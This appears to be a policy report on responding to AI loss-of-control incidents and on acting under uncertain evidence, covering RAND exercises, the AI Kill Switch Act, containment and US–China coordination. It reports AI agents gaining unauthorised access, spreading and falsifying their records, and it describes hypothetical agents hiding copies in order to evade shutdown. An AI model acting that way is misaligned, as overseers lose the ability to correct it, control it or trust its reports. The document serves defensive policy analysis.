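
| | Not yet embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A nuisance that developers can contain | A swarm of simple agents that copy themselves and are hard to eradicate |
| More capable | A brief period before the system spreads | A system that resists control and has prepared for countermeasures |

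Underestimating capability is especially harmful in the cases in the left-hand column. Responders who mistake a highly capable system for a nuisance may watch it for a day when they should have disconnected it within an hour. If the system doubled the number of machines it controlled every two hours, a 12-hour delay would leave responders with 64 times as many machines to deal with.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, emphasises three factors that are easier for responders to establish than a system's capabilities: its deployment context (where and for what people use it), its affordances (the tools and resources it can reach) and its permissions. A company can record all three beforehand. If an agent was given access only to a test server, responders can start by isolating that server. But an agent may have more access than the company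 recorded, since it may have gained access that nobody granted, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

The plans can complement one another. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer a way to raise the alarm, Stix and colleagues a way to limit exposure beforehand, and Gruetzemacher a way to choose a response. Somebody still has to decide which warning should trigger which response. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, although responders would need both to tell an accident from an adversary. It also uses the strict definition of loss of control, so it would exclude many incidents that raised the warning level.

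### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, describes four exercises in which people acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. Fifty people took part over about two months in 2025. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them senior enough to have held roles like those in the exercises. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

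Each two-hour exercise had two parts. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and essential services had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants had to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent further attacks. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were now spreading around the world and taking over factories, and nobody knew their motives.

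The best response depended on who was responsible. If China had attacked, participants wanted to deter it from exploiting the crisis around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting alone, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so participants looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications.

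Participants had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, no good way to shut down selected systems and little idea of what a shutdown would do to the economy. They wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, but noted that most of these people work for private companies. One group pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the communications that officials would use to coordinate a response. Participants also had no reliable way to attack the agents, and their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

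Two groups discussed what the public should do. Some participants thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

An exercise like this can show which questions experienced people ask and which tools they want but don't have. It cannot show how likely such an attack is or whether their responses would work, because RAND wrote the scenario and nobody simulated how the agents would react. RAND also chose a severe case and made small changes between runs. RAND plans further exercises that give participants some of the missing tools, such as the ability to identify an attacker quickly. Comparing those runs with the earlier ones could indicate which tools change people's decisions.

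The scenario also made the response easier by giving participants a confirmed culprit after a week. OpenAI needed nine days to link its own agents to the July breach, even though it had records of what they had done.

### What responders could disconnect

Gruetzemacher identifies five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. He lists them roughly in order of the harm that shutting them down would cause. Losing digital networks for days could break supply chains. Widespread power loss would interrupt medical care and supplies of food and water, and could affect billions of people.

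He proposes that responders use a class of measure only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would cause. Uncertain capability makes this rule hard to apply. Suppose isolating one data centre costs $5 million and isolating a whole cloud region costs $200 million. Isolating the data centre is enough if the agent cannot spread, but if it can, that step will fail and the incident will cost a further $10 billion. If isolating the region would certainly work, it has the lower expected cost when the chance that the agent can spread is above about 2%. Responders with only a rough capability estimate could not reliably tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance.

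The same calculation is dangerous when responders are deciding whether to shut down a power grid, because even a small chance of catastrophe might seem to justify the shutdown. Shutting down the grid would certainly kill people, and false alarms could be far more common than real catastrophes. Gruetzemacher requires very high confidence before such a step, but accepts that responders may not be able to reach it quickly.

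Any of these measures could fail. Disconnecting data centres works only if authorities know which ones the system is using and can reach them. An agent that had copied itself to home computers might keep running. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of a lot of resources before anyone detects it, and that ordinary tools such as firewalls may not be enough. Gruetzemacher therefore wants circuit-breakers to disconnect the system by default if someone, or the system itself, tampers with them.

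### A kill switch in law

Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) quotes Congressman Ted Lieu as saying that no US law requires AI companies to keep a way of shutting down their systems. Lieu and his Republican colleague Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from taking new requests, block users, reduce its computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to take these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, and the company, not the government, would carry it out.

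Events that could justify an order include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Unintended behaviour that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify. A death toll is easier to establish than a hidden ability, but an order based on one can only come after people have died.

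The bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and that earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. A company with annual sales of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day, so the fine for defying an order would be less than a fifth of its daily revenue.

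The bill would probably not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outside users and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Most of the agents in July were copies of an unreleased model that was taking a test. Even if the bill had covered them, officials could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the agents until someone knew they were OpenAI's.

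Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has broader doubts about such a law. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says the government is very unlikely to stop a cyber intrusion immediately with it, and is more likely to use it wrongly. He also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

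His point about speed is a good argument against relying first on a government order, since the agents in July spread within hours and officials would have to consult one another before issuing one. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to keep a working shutdown mechanism, which their own staff could use at once. OpenAI overlooked a running copy of its own model after the July breach, so a legal duty to maintain such a mechanism and hold regular drills could be useful even if the government never issued an order. The power to issue orders is more open to misuse than this duty, since a government could use it to punish a company it disliked.

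The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. He joins the leadership of a Democratic-controlled House in January, so he would be well placed to reintroduce it if it fails.

### Models that nobody can recall

A shutdown order works for a model that its developer hosts, because every request passes through computers the company controls. It cannot stop downloaded copies, which run on their owners' hardware, and the developer may not know who has them. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and authorities found and deleted 99.9% of the copies, 100 would remain, and any of them could be copied again. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify such models with little oversight, which can make problems harder to detect.

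The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company operates and offers to others through its own service, so it does not cover models that people download and run themselves. A government could still order websites to stop distributing a dangerous model, or ask cloud companies to refuse to run it. These measures would slow its spread and make large-scale use harder, but they would do little about copies already on private computers.

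Running a model independently of its developer also has benefits. Hugging Face had to investigate the July attack with a model it ran itself. Anyone who could disable every copy of a model could also disable the tools defenders were using. The best opportunity to prevent harm from a downloadable model is therefore before release, when tests are the main evidence of what it can do. Because developers cannot reverse such a release, they need a larger safety margin.

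### Recovery and learning

Containing a system does not remove it, and Gruetzemacher warns that reconnecting networks too early would undo the responders' work. He describes an agent that hides pieces of itself on many home computers, along with a small program that reads the news. When the program finds that restrictions are being lifted, it reassembles the agent. No known system has done this, but the access keys left behind in July let other agents regain control of some of OpenAI's systems.

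How thoroughly responders would have to search again depends on the system's capabilities. If an agent can only reuse stolen passwords, changing every password may be enough. If it can hide in the software that starts a computer, responders may have to replace the machine. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while checks continue, which would restore some services without trusting every machine. He also discusses a proposal by RAND's Michael Vermeer for an AI that hunts down the rogue system. This AI would probably need to have as few limits as its target, so people might end up with a second system they could not control.

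How harmful recovery would be depends heavily on preparation. Stored food, backup power and spare medical supplies would make a shutdown less deadly and leaders more willing to order one. They would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or a storm, so they are worth having even if estimates of AI capability turn out to be wrong. Gruetzemacher also proposes more specialised defences, such as robots that stop working unless people regularly send them a coded authorisation, and power plants that keep physical off switches no software can override.

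A company can prepare on a smaller scale. If the software company runs its product without the agent for one day every few months, it will find out which tasks nobody remembers how to do. This also protects against passive loss of control.

Gruetzemacher wants each incident to lead to better defences. That requires trustworthy records, and the agents in July falsified some of theirs. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve a model's weights and operating records after an order, so investigators could test the same model again and study what went wrong. But keeping the weights also leaves a dangerous model that someone could steal.

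### National emergency plans

Countries differ in whether they include AI in general emergency planning. China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. China grades emergencies at four levels, and the level helps determine which tier of government takes charge. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance updated in September 2025, lists loss of control as a risk of AI.

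A general emergency plan gives Chinese officials a chain of command they already know how to use, which helps when they have only hours to act. But it has no method for grading the severity of an AI incident whose extent is unknown, and having such a plan is not evidence that officials could find and stop an agent quickly.

The United States has no comparable official scale for AI incidents. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for helping the country withstand disasters, but Gruetzemacher finds it unclear whether its plans would be adequate for a nationwide loss of important infrastructure. The European Commission can recall a model, but this power is designed for regulating products, and the process could be too slow for an agent that is already spreading.

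### The US–China incident channel

All four of RAND's groups wanted to set up a way to talk to China about a rogue AI system before a crisis. The US and Chinese governments had been discussing one since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Later that year the two sides did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026 after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills alarmed both governments.

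In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's announcement. The two are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

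VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* points out that neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes two experts who suggest different triggers for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Governments using Triolo's trigger would send far more warnings, and send them earlier. Limiting warnings to serious harm, as Chan expects, would make each one harder to ignore, but it might arrive after the damage was done.

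Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. A government cannot warn another about an incident its own companies have not noticed or reported.

A government might hesitate to warn another country about an AI agent that is out of control, even when it has the facts. The warning would reveal something about what its companies' systems can do, and the other country might suspect an attack, since a deliberate attacker would also have reason to call it an accident. The warning would be more convincing if it included evidence the other country could check, such as the addresses of the machines involved or a way to block the agent. Governments could agree in advance on what such a warning should contain without sharing anything about how their models work.

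Progress since September has been modest. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

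There is no public record of the governments using the channel, though they might keep an alert secret. They could test it by sending each other practice warnings and timing how long each takes to reach someone with the authority to disconnect a data centre.

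## When should institutions act on incomplete evidence?

Governments and companies usually want good evidence before they accept an expensive precaution, but with AI, that evidence may arrive too late for the precaution to help. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this an evidence dilemma. Suppose a legislature bases a law on tests of today's models and takes 18 months to pass it. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, agents will be able to complete tasks about 23 times as long by the time the law passes. If it doubles every seven months, the tasks will be about six times as long.

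Acting early can also go wrong. A legislature that passed a law for chatbots a few years ago might have included nothing useful about AI agents, and might now struggle to agree on a replacement. The evidence institutions need before taking a precaution therefore depends on its drawbacks, how much it would help and how easily it could be reversed.

### How three expert bodies judge the risk

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), by the directors of the UK's AISI, contains a recent official judgement. Burnham read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times). Two international bodies had already given judgements that year.

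| Body | Date | Judgement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) | Early 2026 | Current systems lack the capabilities to bring about a loss of control | Considers a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030 |
| UN Panel | July 2026 | Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking | Broad consensus, though members need not endorse every point |
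| UK AI Security Institute | November 2026 | Capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them | "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" |

These judgements are compatible because they concern different things: what systems could do in early 2026, how good control methods are, and where current trends lead. None includes a probability. They are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio led the first report and co-chairs the Panel.

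AISI drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. According to Inc. Russia, the average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work a day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares. These figures measure how much work companies give their agents, but they are weaker evidence of faster progress because an agent can run for days and produce little of value.

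The letter acknowledges this kind of doubt. It notes that much of its data comes from companies' own estimates, and that shortages of computing power or training data, or AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress. It also says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This claim is easier to defend than the forecast because it could be true even if the techniques later turn out to work.

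### How much forecasts differ

AISI thinks using AI to build AI could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI policy, argues that recent evidence, including a METR report, suggests companies could fully automate AI research that year. Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, are more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but think it is less clear how much this would accelerate AI capabilities or whether it would create severe risks.

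Bengio and colleagues consider a very wide range of outcomes plausible. Suppose the best agents can now complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, or one working week. If progress stops, the figure will still be 40 hours in December 2030. If the figure doubles every seven months, it will be about 4,600 hours, or more than two working years. If it doubles every four months, it will be about 164,000 hours, or 82 working years. The last figure is not a forecast, since a trend can break long before then. But a government planning for 2030 cannot rule out either end of the range with much confidence.

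Measured trends also change quickly. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI once found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February, its estimate had fallen to under five months. A planner using the older figure would expect task length to grow eightfold over two years, but if it doubled every five months, it would grow 28-fold.

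### A break-even calculation

A government can still decide whether a precaution is worthwhile without knowing the exact risk. Let p be the probability of a disaster without the precaution, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and c the cost of the precaution. It is worth taking when:

p × r × L > c

The break-even probability is therefore c / (r × L). If the loss would be a thousand times the cost, this probability depends on r as follows.

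| Share of the risk removed (r) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

Public debate is mostly about p, the probability of catastrophe. *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%. President Trump said, when asked, that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction. The article also cites former US vice-president Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine", which held that the government had to act on even a remote chance of a terrorist nuclear weapon. But a rule based only on p and the size of the loss, L, would justify even an expensive precaution that did nothing.

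People disagree at least as much about r. For example, Dario Amodei considers Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training substantial, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. In the same model, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes before companies use new models for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. Lifland, who works for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, calls these figures highly uncertain.

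Even an exact estimate of the delay would not determine r. Two extra months reduce the risk only if developers use them to solve a problem they would otherwise have left unsolved. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, a two-month delay might reduce the risk very little.

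Disagreements about the chance of disaster and about how much a precaution would reduce it can partly cancel out. Suppose one adviser thinks advanced AI is fairly easy to control, with a 1% chance of disaster, and that a modest precaution would remove half that risk. Another thinks it is very hard to control, with a 20% chance of disaster, and that the same precaution would remove only 2% of the risk. The precaution lowers the chance of disaster by 0.5 percentage points in the first adviser's view and 0.4 in the second's. If the loss from a disaster would be a thousand times the cost of the precaution, both should support it, although the second would also want much stronger measures.

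### The value of waiting

Waiting for evidence can be better than acting now, even when acting now is worthwhile. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and cuts the risk of a $1 billion loss by a tenth. A government thinks there is a 40% chance that the danger is real. If it is, the probability of the loss is 5%, and if it isn't, the probability is zero. The overall probability is therefore 2%, so acting now avoids an expected $2 million in losses, a net gain of $1 million.

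Suppose a free study could show whether the danger is real before any disaster could happen. The government could wait for the result and pay for the precaution only if the danger was real. Waiting would be worth $1.6 million on average, because there is a 40% chance of a $4 million gain. But if the delay made the precaution half as effective, waiting would be worth only $600,000, and the government should act now.

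Waiting for more evidence may work badly for AI. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, AISI warns in its letter that signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement, may appear only once it has begun. AISI also points out that companies use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, so governments could be waiting for evidence that companies already have.

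Some precautions are also hard to reverse. A government can lift a temporary pause within days, but an agency with broad powers over AI may be hard to abolish. Institutions therefore have a reason to wait before taking precautions they cannot undo, even though the risk of an irreversible loss makes early action more valuable. This favours measures that expire unless someone renews them, especially when the danger would be permanent.

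### Waiting, cheap measures and triggers

The best case for waiting is that people know too little to write good rules. A government that acts now might regulate the wrong danger, while evidence about AI is arriving quickly. But a government that waits would have to collect that evidence, since companies hold most of it. Waiting could also lead to worse laws. Wiblin expects Congress to act after the next shocking incident, when legislators who know little about AI will face an angry public. Fist and colleagues worry that a political backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

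Fist and colleagues therefore propose measures that governments would not regret much if the fears proved wrong. Under their criteria, a measure should:

- target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- avoid slowing the spread of existing AI
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely
- not put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage
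- not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Their 23 recommendations range from reporting rules to technology for verifying international agreements. They want companies to publish more about how AI progress works, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020, but would reserve legal requirements mainly for information about managing risks. They think most frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the general science, so publishing it would reveal little.

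Cheap measures have lower break-even probabilities, but they may leave most of the risk. Suppose a slowdown removes 10% of a risk and breaks even at a probability of 1%. A reporting rule that costs a hundredth as much and removes 0.5% of the risk breaks even at 0.2%, so it is easier to justify, but it leaves 99.5% of the risk. The rule may be most useful for helping a government learn whether it needs the slowdown.

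Some measures on the list are not clearly low-regret. Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time for managing risks and increase its leverage in negotiations. But restricting chips could make China less willing to negotiate.

Governments could also commit now to actions they would take only after a specified finding. Fist and colleagues propose first defining a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to create severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. In June, Anthropic similarly asked AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

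A trigger can keep the benefit of waiting without losing as much time. In the example above, waiting became a mistake because the precaution was half as effective after the study. If the government had already passed the law and trained the inspectors, it could have acted as soon as the result arrived.

This works only if somebody can measure the trigger in time. OpenAI has published values for the measure behind its proposed capability limits, but outsiders cannot yet verify them. Amodei would let a qualified agency set thresholds but suggests no values. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, partly because he does not think safety assessments are ready to be used for deciding when development should continue. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but limiting it would also slow some harmless research.

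### Proposals to slow development

The strongest proposals would slow the most advanced AI development before anyone proves that it is dangerous. In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees called for governments to do this. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He expects progress "will still seem fast".

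On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed with principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Diario TI summarises in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. Regulators could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also require embedded evaluators and the 60-to-90-day wait, during which companies could still use a new model for safety work.

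Lifland would go further, pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Unlike Lifland's pause, a permanent ban would rule out the benefits of such systems even if researchers later learned how to control them.

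### Objections to slowing down

Slowing AI could cause deaths by delaying medical treatments. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a slowdown delayed treatments by three months, and those treatments would have saved a million lives a year, about 250,000 people would die as a result.

If the slowdown removed 1% of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, it would prevent more deaths than it caused as long as that risk was above about 0.3%. If it removed only 0.01% of the risk, the risk would have to be above 31%. The lost benefits are therefore a strong objection to a slowdown that achieves almost nothing, but the objection becomes weak as the gain in safety grows. Slowing the development of new models also need not slow the use of existing ones in medicine.

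A slowdown might also help less careful rivals. Trump argues that the United States will be in a very bad position if it does not win in AI, and Amodei has a similar worry about authoritarian states. Suppose a careful developer has a 4% chance of causing a disaster if it builds advanced AI first, while a careless rival has a 10% chance. If the rival has a 10% chance of being first, the total risk is 4.6%. Suppose slowing down halves the careful developer's risk to 2% but raises the rival's chance of being first to 30%. The total then falls only slightly, to 4.4%. If the rival's chance rises to 40% instead, the total is 5.2%, which is higher than it was without the slowdown.

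The best reply is that everyone should slow down together. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep more cautious companies from losing ground to less cautious ones. Lifland wants a deal with China because he thinks the United States' lead is far too short for the slowdown he considers necessary. Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter chip export controls to protect the lead during a slowdown. Wiblin thinks China may already be stealing American companies' model weights. If so, racing ahead could also speed up China's progress, and better security would do more to protect the lead.

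Powers to slow AI could also concentrate control over it. A government could block a company it disliked, or large companies could shape rules that kept out newcomers. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed warnings from a departing Anthropic employee as a coordinated effort to scare the public into supporting onerous regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial interests are a good reason to examine their proposals closely, but not evidence that the danger is invented. Jensen Huang, who blamed the cybersecurity industry for the latest fears, also has a commercial interest in the outcome because his company, Nvidia, sells AI chips.

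Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies and require a defined process for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland expects contested judgements anyway but prefers them to letting companies assess their own risks. Leaving AI unregulated would not keep power dispersed. The Panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian capture.

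False alarms are another drawback of acting on incomplete evidence. Suppose regulators test five companies' models four times a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a danger. They would raise one false alarm a year on average. If real dangers were much rarer, most alarms would be false, and after several expensive pauses people might ignore a real one. A regulator could limit the harm by starting with a small response, such as a two-week delay with further tests, and by publishing its reasons for raising the alarm. But if a system could cause serious harm within hours, the regulator might have to stop it immediately and accept more false alarms.

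### What governments have done

The Trump administration has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Its review scheme gives the government 30 days to examine new models before release and does not cover open-source models. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) cites a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The White House told Sanger and Volz that it continues to balance innovation and security.

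By early December, Congress had several relevant bills before it but had not passed a law to slow AI development. July's FRONTIER Act would make companies send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. June's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover unreleased models that showed, without being prompted, they could substantially speed up AI research. Lawmakers were also negotiating over whether to add three technology export bills to defence legislation that had to pass by year-end, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

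November's elections made stronger laws more likely. Wiblin reports that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, but he doubts that Congress yet has the votes to override a veto of strong rules. He suggests that Congress put measures such as more funding for the US testing centre into spending bills that a president would find hard to veto.

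Britain has announced more AI measures than it has put into law. Burnham is setting up a government committee on AI, and AISI plans to propose voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models, making automated research transparent and managing risks. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British regulation, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting and of legal powers to access models and stop AI systems.

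Burnham also wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit. The compact's principles would be human control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. These principles could support an agreement to slow development, but they don't set a maximum pace or specify when a country would have to stop a company. Burnham has said that waiting until the summit to act would be too late.
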